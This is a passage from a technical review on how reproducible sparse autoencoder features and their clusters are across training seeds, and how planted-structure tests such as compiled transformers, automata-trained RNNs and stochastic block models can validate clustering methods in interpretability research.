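where n is the number of features and π is the matching that makes the sum largest. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, although the formula compares directions and not activations.

An average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the features returned. For example, the average is 0.80 if 70% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other 30% have 0.45.

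Two features can also point the same way but be active on different inputs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured both properties in SAEs for the image model CLIP. For one type of SAE, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.69, but the correlation between the features' coefficients was only 0.28.

### Random dictionaries as a null baseline

Matching picks the best partner for each direction from thousands of candidates, so even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the best of 16,384 random candidates has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with a given direction. In 128 dimensions, the figure is about 0.34. An average matching score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for random dictionaries of the same size and dimension. *PhysSAE* (2026), for example, reports both.

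*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) shows how much this comparison can change a conclusion. Its SAEs were trained on a stored set of activations with limited computing power. Their reconstruction error, the usual measure of training, seemed to have converged. Yet their features matched across seeds hardly better than random directions, with decoder similarity within 1.5% of the random baseline. If that baseline were 0.30, for example, the similarity would be at most about 0.305. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, while agreement in activations and in functional tests lagged behind.

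In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the average nearest cosine rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73. That was 2.44 times the random baseline, so the baseline must have been about 0.30. A multiple of the baseline can show that a match is not random, but not that it is close. In Pythia-410M, the score reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline, but random directions score only a little over 0.1 in that model's 1,024 dimensions, so the actual cosine was roughly 0.5.

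Liu also found that high stability at an early checkpoint did not last. Replacing inactive features during training raised the score to 0.888 at epoch 10, perhaps because the replacements in both runs started from the same poorly reconstructed inputs. The score then fell below that of SAEs trained without replacement.

More data has a similar effect to longer training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features met a strict matching rule. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also proved that the features converge if the runs share an objective, have enough data, and reach the best solution, and that solution is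 unique apart from the order of the features. Convergence in k-means also depends on a unique best solution, and in both cases that solution does not have to be the set of features the network uses.

Random directions are also a lenient baseline, because they spread over the whole space while real features may be concentrated in part of it. If two SAEs each had 1,000 features pointing at random within the same 20-dimensional subspace, about 19% of the features would have a match above 0.7 by chance. A stricter baseline would use random directions with the same covariance as the real features.

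### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input and set the rest to zero. The two SAEs in a pair shared 42% of their features when each had about 32,000 features for one layer of Pythia-160M, and only 30% when each had 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B.

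Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing features, but across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. This share falls with each added SAE, and the decline fits a curve that levels off above zero. The fit suggests that some features would stay unique however many SAEs were trained, although nine is a small number to extrapolate from.

Many unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and a language model using that description predicted the feature's activity with 91% accuracy. Its closest available partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation. A cluster of well-described features can therefore be specific to one seed.

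Comparisons between published SAEs may not test the effect of changing the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Features that match across layers in that collection may be similar partly because their SAEs shared a starting point.

Smaller SAE dictionaries are more repeatable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in another run fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many active features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 features to classify steps of reasoning, and on average 93.3% of the features reappeared across five seeds. For a short list of categories, a tiny SAE may work better than clustering thousands of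 unstable features.

The number of active features, k, also affects stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (November 2026) trained three SAEs of 8,192 features for each of three values of k on the small model Pythia-70m. They called a feature stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of the features were stable at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

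At k = 256, only 21% of features were active often enough to count as live, and only about 16% of those live features were stable. The activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE that uses 256 directions at a time is hardly sparse, and many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the data equally well. This collapse is therefore evidence about extreme settings more than about TopK SAEs in general.

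Two checks support the matches at lower k. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves all the angles within it, no pair reached 0.7. Stable features and their matches were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. This is far above the average of 0.28 in *Beyond SAEs*, partly because that average includes poorly matched pairs. However, all the runs used the data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

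The same study found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to return. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN keep only features in crowded regions, so the features in their clusters may be more stable than those in the dictionary as a whole. Nobody seems to have tested whether the clusters themselves return.

### Whether TopK SAEs are the more stable kind

Song and colleagues report more optimistic results. They trained seven types of SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, and TopK SAEs reached an MCC of about 0.80, among the highest of the seven. Frequent features matched best, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest. Pairs with higher cosines also received more similar descriptions.

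This average is consistent with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported, because they used a stricter score and twice as many features. But the two papers have conflicting results on which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs, which use ReLU with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more stable than these older ones.

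Gerasimov and colleagues side with ReLU. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a new run contains a match of at least 0.7. They called features stable if this was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. Their results for layer 7 of GPT-2 include:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
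| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs reconstruct the activations less well than TopK SAEs at a given sparsity, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off. But poorer reconstruction doesn't explain the whole difference in stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features explains nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and has far fewer unstable features. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features.

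The conflict is more likely due to tuning than to the use of an average instead of a threshold, since ReLU remained the most stable type at every threshold Gerasimov and colleagues tried. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type its highest MCC, while most researchers tune for reconstruction and sparsity. Their standard SAEs also had many rare features with poor matches, which pull down an average over the whole dictionary.

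Their theory and simulations also favour TopK. They prove that TopK SAEs recover a unique dictionary if, among other conditions, every data point combines exactly k features and reconstruction is nearly perfect. In simulations that met the condition on k, TopK recovered the true features with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. In real activations, k is unknown and probably varies from token to token.

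ReLU SAEs can also be unstable. Li trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on image models, and at one layer only 20% of the matched pairs had both encoder and decoder cosine similarities above 0.7. On balance, the evidence favours ReLU for language models, but results vary enough between settings that researchers should measure the stability of the SAE whose features they cluster.

### Unstable features and the subspaces they share

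Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to find out what the unstable features are. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

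They then removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction error only modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. The imbalance makes the result stronger, because four average unstable features are active more often in total than one stable feature. However, the result is an average over ordinary text, and a feature for an uncommon language could be unimportant on average but essential in the few passages that use it.

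More training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable share was 21.9% at layer 4 but only 3.1% at layer 10. For SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although the automatic descriptions could still score well. This is a useful null baseline because it runs the whole SAE procedure on a network that has learned nothing.

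The unstable features followed a pattern that was similar across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions spreads. In sets of equal size, unstable features spread over about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. The main directions of the unstable set in one run captured the unstable set in another run almost as well as that run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by direction worked nearly as well on a new seed as on the one it was trained on.

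A set of features can span the same subspace in two runs without any feature returning. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular features, and a second SAE has three perpendicular features whose cosines with them are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| a₂ | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| a₃ | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

No cosine reaches 0.7, so none of the features has a match. But the squared cosines in each row add up to 1, so each a is an exact weighted sum of the three b's. The two sets span the same three-dimensional space and differ only in how they divide it.

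Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspace that the SAEs learned for them was far more similar across runs than expected by chance. This shows that crowding in a low-dimensional subspace is enough to make features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not conclude that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

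The real case is also much less extreme than the artificial one, where the plane takes up 2 of 32 dimensions. GPT-2's unstable features spread over about 60% of the space, and any two large sets of directions learned from the same activations would share much of a subspace that big. The classifier's transfer and the comparison at equal size are therefore better evidence than the overlap alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. Archetypal SAEs, which tie features to points in the training data, are designed to produce stable features from a single run. An analyst could also cluster only the features that recur often, but this requires training several SAEs and leaves part of each dictionary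 out of the summary.

### Ablating a feature and its match

If two matched features are the same, removing either one should have the same effect on the network. Li tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs in each of three settings and 2,560 matched pairs per setting. For each pair, he removed one feature's contribution at a middle or late layer and recorded the change in the model's output, δ. He then did the same with its match, which gave δ′, and computed

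ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

over 500 new images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A match with an effect in the same direction but only half as large has an ε of exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

The share of pairs that passed varied widely, from 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2 to 41% in SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. None passed when one SAE had random decoder directions or when Li permuted the matches, so matching does find real counterparts. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed, so a count based on directions can overstate how many features have the same effect.

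A short calculation explains how close directions can fail. At the layer where the SAE operates, the same error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across image patches, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those coefficients. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.48, almost twice the limit, even though the directions are nearly parallel. A rule based on this formula wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 pairs per setting. It is cheaper than full ablation because it does not run the network's later layers.

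Li also tried to reproduce the effect of each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. This should help if the second run merely divides the same subspace differently. It almost never helped among pairs without a close match, and at most 11 passed in any setting. This is some evidence against the subspace explanation but doesn't refute it, because coefficients cannot be negative. Two sets of features can therefore span the same space and still be active on different inputs, as the three a's and b's could be. Li also used image models and a different type of SAE from Gerasimov and colleagues.

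### Groups that return without their members

A cluster could therefore be more reproducible than its features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear with a different seed, but that broader semantic clusters may be more consistent. Matching features one by one would miss such a cluster. In the three-feature example, the two groups have no matching features, although they cover exactly the same space.

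It would be better to compare what whole clusters contribute. For each token, the analyst can sum fᵢdᵢ over the features in a cluster to get the part of the activation vector that the cluster accounts for. Li's error can then be used to compare this vector with the one for each cluster from another run. This doesn't require matching features, and it is sensitive to differences in both direction and activity.

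The comparison needs random groups of the same size as a baseline, because large groups agree almost automatically. If two SAEs both reconstruct the activations well, their full sets of features must produce nearly the same output, even if they share no individual features. The same effect would raise agreement for a cluster with half the dictionary's features. The random groups should also be active about as often as the real cluster, since frequently active features reappear more reliably.

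Groups are easier to compare when their members are the same items in every run. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the weights that a language model uses to score each possible next token. Each SAE feature defines a group of tokens, and the researchers tested whether these groups recur when the SAE is retrained. Retraining does not change the tokens, so the groups can be compared member by member.

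Clusters of features, such as the lobes of Gemma-2-2b, have no such fixed members. A similar test of the lobes would require retraining the SAE, clustering its new features and checking whether the new lobes are active on the same texts as the original ones.

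## Tests on networks whose structure is known

Repeated runs can produce the same wrong groups, and nobody knows the right ones in a real language model. Researchers therefore also test their methods on ground-truth models, whose groups they know in advance.

### How a planted test works

The researcher builds a network or dataset with known groups, runs the clustering method, and compares its clusters with those groups. The researcher chooses the method's settings, such as the number of clusters, without using the known groups. The method misses a group if no cluster overlaps it enough, for example with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.75. A cluster is spurious if it doesn't overlap any group by that much.

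If 400 items form four planted groups of 100, a method that merges two groups produces a cluster that overlaps each of them by only 0.5, so it misses two groups and reports one false one. A method that splits a group in half misses one group and reports two false ones. The test should count both merges and splits, because a method that puts every item in its own cluster never merges groups, and a method that puts all items together never splits one. The test should also include data with no planted groups, where any division the method reports is false.

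Researchers can get a known structure by generating synthetic data directly from chosen features or groups, without any network. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, used artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Synthetic data gives the researcher full control, but it has only the properties the researcher thought to include.

Researchers can also compile a network from a known program instead of training it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns readable programs for tasks such as sorting a list or checking parentheses into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 such programs with their compiled weights. The role of each part of these networks is known, but their weights are probably much tidier than those that training produces.

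Researchers can also train a network on a task with known parts, such as reading two digits or adding two numbers. This gives realistic weights, but the researcher knows the parts of the task, not the parts of the network. If the clusters do not match the parts of the task, either the clustering failed or the network solved the task another way. Filan and colleagues' halves datasets have this problem.

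*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* reduces the problem by training networks towards a visible layout. Its small networks learned to steer an agent through grid worlds, and training penalised connections between distant neurons. In two of the three environments, a strong penalty produced fully separate modules for the different axes of movement. The standard Louvain algorithm, which searches for high modularity, split these modules into smaller pieces. A modified version that merges neighbouring pieces found the whole modules, but it was designed with these networks in mind and needs testing on others.

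### Recurrent networks and automata

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Many methods for analysing RNNs assume that hidden states with the same meaning form clusters. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clustering hypothesis and tests it on tasks where the correct groups are known.

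The ground truth came from 59 finite automata. A finite automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads determines its next state. For example, an automaton that accepts words with an even number of a's needs two states, "even" and "odd". Of the 59 automata, 54 were random, with up to 12 states, and five came from earlier work, including a model of a messaging server. Each was minimal, meaning that no two of its states could be merged without changing its behaviour.

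Researchers trained 1,416 RNNs of four types to reproduce the outputs of automata and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They then ran 2,000 words through each RNN and its automaton in parallel. This gave about 10,000 hidden states per network, each labelled with the automaton's state at that moment. The clustering algorithms were not given these labels.

The team scored each cluster by its ambiguity,

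−Σ p(q) log p(q),

where p(q) is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states. Ambiguity is 0 if the whole cluster belongs to one state and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. A clustering is perfect if every cluster scores 0.

With eight times as many clusters as automaton states, k-means separated the states perfectly in 58% of the networks. Its average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Logistic regression, which was given the state labels, separated the states perfectly in 91% of networks. So in many networks the states occupied separate regions, but k-means put points from different regions in the same cluster.

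Mean shift, which moves cluster centres towards dense regions, was perfect for up to 99% of the networks, depending on its settings. But it sometimes returned about 1,500 clusters for 2,500 hidden states, and Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that such small clusters make high accuracy trivial. Ambiguity penalises putting different true states in the same cluster, but not splitting one state across several clusters. If ten equally common states are each split evenly into eight clusters, the ambiguity is a perfect 0, while the ARI with the true partition is about 0.20.

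The extra clusters may reflect real structure in the networks. The team also built RNNs directly from automata, and these have a dense cluster for each transition, so one state can have several clusters. When the team converted perfect clusterings of trained networks into automata and merged states with the same future behaviour, they recovered the original automata. The clusters were therefore finer than the true states but consistent with them. However, the test was not fully blind, because the team set the number of k-means clusters to a multiple of the true number of states.

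The result also depended on how well the network had learned its task. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training, with rank correlations of −0.87, −0.96 and −0.90 for three types of RNN. In another experiment, the team trained 95 RNNs to 100% accuracy, starting from constructed weights with added noise. With the same number of clusters per state, k-means was perfect for 90 of them. Accuracy may not explain all of this improvement, since the starting weights were designed to produce clusters. Still, a poorly trained network is not a fair test of a clustering method, because the groups may not have formed yet.

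### Whether SAEs recover planted features

SAE features may be wrong even before they are clustered. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation vector as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features. They measured recovery by the cosine between each planted direction and the closest SAE direction.

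When all planted features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs rather than to each input, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common features.

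An SAE can reconstruct activations well with wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation vector typically has a cosine of about 0.34, which accounts for 0.34², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. If each of 20 successive choices removed 12% of what remained, they would explain about 92% in total. Later choices remove a somewhat smaller share, and most SAEs choose all their features at once, but 92% is far enough above 70% that an SAE could still reach 70% without a single correct feature.

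A better search can make this problem worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that SAEs that choose features one after another improved their reconstruction by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, without learning the planted features.

A cluster of such features may group mixtures that the SAE created, and it will probably leave out rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues did not cluster their features, but their data would be well suited to testing this. The planted features activated independently, so any co-occurrence clusters among the SAE features would be artifacts of the SAE or the clustering algorithm.

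### Random baselines on real models

The true features of a real model are unknown, so one study compared trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with partly random ones. Most were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the comparison was repeated on a later layer and on Llama-3-8B. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains only the encoder. Another, called the "soft-frozen" decoder, trains the directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. A third fixes the encoder weights at random values, so random directions largely determine which inputs activate each feature.

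The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. Probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as sentiment; guessing would score about 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
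| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team also had a language model describe features and predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. Its predictions were almost as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90), so a good description is weak evidence that training found the right direction.

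Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is too strong. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and none of the three baselines comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. In their significance tests, the trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons and did better on probing or editing in 41 of 60.

The soft-frozen baseline can also learn a lot about the real features, despite starting from random directions. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a perpendicular true feature satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. The best chance match among this SAE's 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. The fixed random decoder is a stricter test, so its probing score of 0.69 is better evidence that such scores cannot show that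 features are real.

Groups of features could still be meaningful when single features are not. In a partial test of this, the probe used the five most relevant features, and the best baselines came within 3–8% of the trained SAEs. But those five features were chosen using labelled examples, so this does not test clusters found without labels.

Planted features can also show whether a quality score measures quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data and compared their benchmark scores with how well they recovered the planted features. One benchmark removes features linked to an unwanted association and measures how much less biased a classifier becomes. When it removed many features, it gave higher scores to SAEs with worse recovery. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on the same benchmark fell as SAE training continued. An analyst who used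 this benchmark to choose an SAE for clustering could choose a worse one.

### Separate wiring and separate tasks

Even if the items and clusters are right, clusters of strongly connected neurons may not have separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this by setting the wiring themselves. They built recurrent networks from two fully connected modules and gave each module its own handwritten digit as input. They included only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore identify its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

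For two equal modules of this kind, modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 when none does. They scored specialisation as (a − b)/(a + b), where a measures how strongly a module is linked to its own digit and b how strongly it is linked to the other one. For example, if a readout identifies a module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, the score is 0.5.

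Training a new readout on a module's full hidden state was a poor way to measure a and b. Such a readout could identify the digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random, because the state still contained much of the image. Béna and Goodman therefore passed the information through a bottleneck of five neurons and retrained only the readout after it. They also found the 5% of weights that best identified each digit and counted how many lay in each module. Third, they measured how similar a module's activations stayed when one digit was held fixed and the other changed.

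All three measures rose with Q, but the bottleneck and correlation measures stayed low until Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between modules remained. The weight measure started to rise earlier but was not substantially higher until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, the modules could have little or no specialisation.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) repeated the test with modules of 25 neurons and replaced the weight measure with ablation, which removes one module and records the loss in performance. Specialisation was still weak at Q above 0.4. At Q = 0.4, about 69 of the 625 possible connections run in each direction between the modules, far more than the task needs. Any reasonable clustering of the wiring would find these two modules, but labelling them "reads the left digit" and "reads the right digit"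 would be misleading.

Smaller modules and fewer connections led to more specialisation, while a strong correlation between the two digits prevented it. Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input, and could drop as soon as the modules exchanged information. In some networks, one module made most of the decisions and the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this could also count as specialisation, although their measures do not detect it.

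The experiment shows that separate wiring is not enough to produce separate functions. It is weaker evidence about clusters that form during ordinary training, because the researchers imposed the separation. In ordinary training, neurons may become weakly connected because they have different functions.

### Groups that no method can find

A planted test can also fail because the data contain too little information about the groups. The standard example is the stochastic block model, a random graph with planted groups. In the version with n nodes split into two equal groups, each pair of nodes is linked with probability c_in/n if both are in the same group and c_out/n if they are in different groups. Each node has c = (c_in + c_out)/2 links on average.

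For large graphs with a fixed average number of links, a method can do better than guessing only if

|c_in − c_out| > 2√c.

Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, studied this transition with methods from statistical physics. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2012), in *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model*, proved that recovery is impossible below the threshold. In *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (2013), they gave an efficient algorithm that works above it.

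With c = 9, the two parameters must differ by more than 6. If c_in = 11 and c_out = 7, they differ by only 4. The average node has 5.5 neighbours in its own group and 3.5 in the other, so the groups exist. But no algorithm can use the links alone to assign nodes to groups better than chance, or even to reliably tell the graph from one without groups.

Moore (2017), in *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection*, explains why the limit is sharp. When we infer a node's group from the nodes around it, each step outwards reaches about nine times as many nodes. But only 61% of links stay within a group and 39% cross between groups, so the evidence from each node is multiplied by (0.61 − 0.39)², or about 0.05, at each step. Nine times 0.05 is less than 1, so the total evidence fades with distance. At c_in = 12 and c_out = 6, the multiplier is exactly 1/9, which offsets the ninefold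 growth in nodes.

Below the threshold, a search can mislead as easily as it does on a random graph. Moore gives an example of a random graph with 300 links, where one division into equal halves cuts only 38 links and another cuts only 36, but the two divisions are almost unrelated. This problem is not visible from the small number of cut links, but repeating the search with new seeds would expose it.

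Link weights can raise the detectability threshold. In *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks* (2025), Radicchi, Silva and colleagues analysed modularity-based spectral clustering and found that exponentially distributed weights unrelated to the groups raise the threshold by a factor of √2. Suppose a node has on average 6.5 neighbours in its own group and 2.5 in the other, a difference of 4. The method needs a difference above 3 if it ignores the weights and above 4.2 if it uses them, so it can detect these groups only by ignoring the weights. Weights that do reflect the groups make them easier to detect.

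The limit matters most for sparse graphs, such as heavily pruned networks or co-occurrence graphs that keep only the strongest links. If each node had 900 links, slightly more than 465 neighbours inside its group and fewer than 435 outside would be enough to detect the groups. The exact numbers do not apply to neural networks, whose layers restrict which neurons can connect, but the principle does. Failing to find clusters therefore does not prove that a network has none.

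### Transfer from toy models to large ones

More realistic synthetic data reproduces some known problems with SAEs on language models. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 planted features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same gap between reconstruction and feature quality in this data as in language models. The trees could also be used as planted groups to test clustering methods.

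TopK again recovered features best when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active features, its average best cosine was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. On real Gemma activations, however, TopK SAEs did not clearly beat their random baselines, and the team infers that TopK's advantage is an artefact of simple synthetic data. This does not follow, because their own results show that the measures used on Gemma can miss differences in recovery. Whether TopK finds more of Gemma's real features is still unknown.

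Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, report a more successful transfer from synthetic data to a real model. They changed the SAE objective so that neighbouring image patches tend to share features. This improved the recovery of planted concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On the real image model DINOv2, it also made features correspond better to visual concepts for all four SAE types tested. The DINOv2 result matters more because the synthetic data followed the same spatial assumption as the method, which favours it.

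A failure on toy data is strong evidence against a method only if the toy problem is easier than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their toy problem is easier because its features are independent. But it could be harder in another way, because more of its features are active relative to the number of dimensions. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, chance overlaps with the other 19 add noise of about √19/√100 = 0.44 to the reading of any one feature. With 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the noise would be about 0.26. This comparison is rough, since the number of features Gemma really uses is unknown.

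Unlike most language tasks, the automata and two-digit tasks also have parts that a person can list in advance. In a more relevant test, the analyst would plant groups in surrogate data that matches the real network in its number of items, density of links and spread of activity. The analyst could then make the groups fainter until the method no longer detects them, and report that limit alongside the clusters from the real network.

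## Agreement with human labels and descriptions

In real language models, where no groups are planted, researchers usually judge clusters by how well they match human concepts. Some have a person or a language model name each cluster after the algorithm finds it. Others write down categories first and check whether the clusters match them. A name chosen afterwards is much weaker evidence, because whoever chooses it can fit it to whatever the cluster contains.

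### Why a readable cluster is weak evidence

A small group of random words will often have something in common. Suppose a reader can think of 1,000 properties that a word might have, such as being a verb or having to do with water, and each property holds for a quarter of all words, independently of the others. The chance that five random words all have one particular property is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, but the chance that they share at least one of the 1,000 properties is 62%. With 20 random words, this chance is almost zero. Larger groups can still be given misleading labels, though, because readers often look at only a few examples, accept a label that fits most of them, or choose a very broad label.

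A cluster can also have a real theme that reveals little about the network. A language model has to represent the token it has just read and the one it is about to predict, so items with the same token tend to look similar on almost any measure. A cluster of 50 commas is easy to interpret, but a text search would also have found it. The analyst therefore needs to know how much the clustering adds beyond grouping items by token.

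### Predictions with similar gradients

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of why language models improve smoothly with size. In their theory, a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, and larger models learn more of them, starting with the most frequently used. If how often the skills are used follows a power law, the average error falls as a power law too, which is roughly what researchers observe. Michaud and colleagues clustered a real model's predictions in a preliminary attempt to find its quanta.

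The experiment used 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a probability above 90%, excluding tokens it could have copied from a repeated phrase earlier in the text. Spectral clustering then grouped these predictions into 400 clusters, averaging 25 each, based on how similar their gradients were in direction.

Putting each prediction in exactly one cluster assumes that each relies on only one skill. The team called this assumption "likely unrealistic", and their data are evidence against it. When they compared Pythia models of increasing size, the error on a single token usually fell at several sizes, which under their theory means that several skills contribute to the prediction. They hoped that very confident predictions would more often depend on one skill.

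The evidence that the clusters correspond to skills came from reading them. Many, though not all, seemed coherent. One contained the next number in various numerical sequences, so the predicted tokens in it differed. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", and another contained the word "time" after "Once upon a".

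Most clusters contained predictions of only one token, such as a comma. Michaud and colleagues judged that the predictions in these clusters usually shared a coherent reason too. They may be right, but a reader who looks for a common reason behind 25 predicted commas will probably find one even if it isn't there.

The gradients themselves favour such clusters. The team excluded the weights that turn the model's last activations into token scores, because those gradients may reflect the output more than the computation. But the model calculates all its other gradients backwards from the output. If we ignore the final normalisation step, the signal that travels back from a prediction of token y is

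δ = Σᵥ pᵥuᵥ − u_y,

where pᵥ is the probability of token v and uᵥ is the vector the model uses to score it. For the output weights of the last block of neurons, the cosine between the gradients of two predictions is

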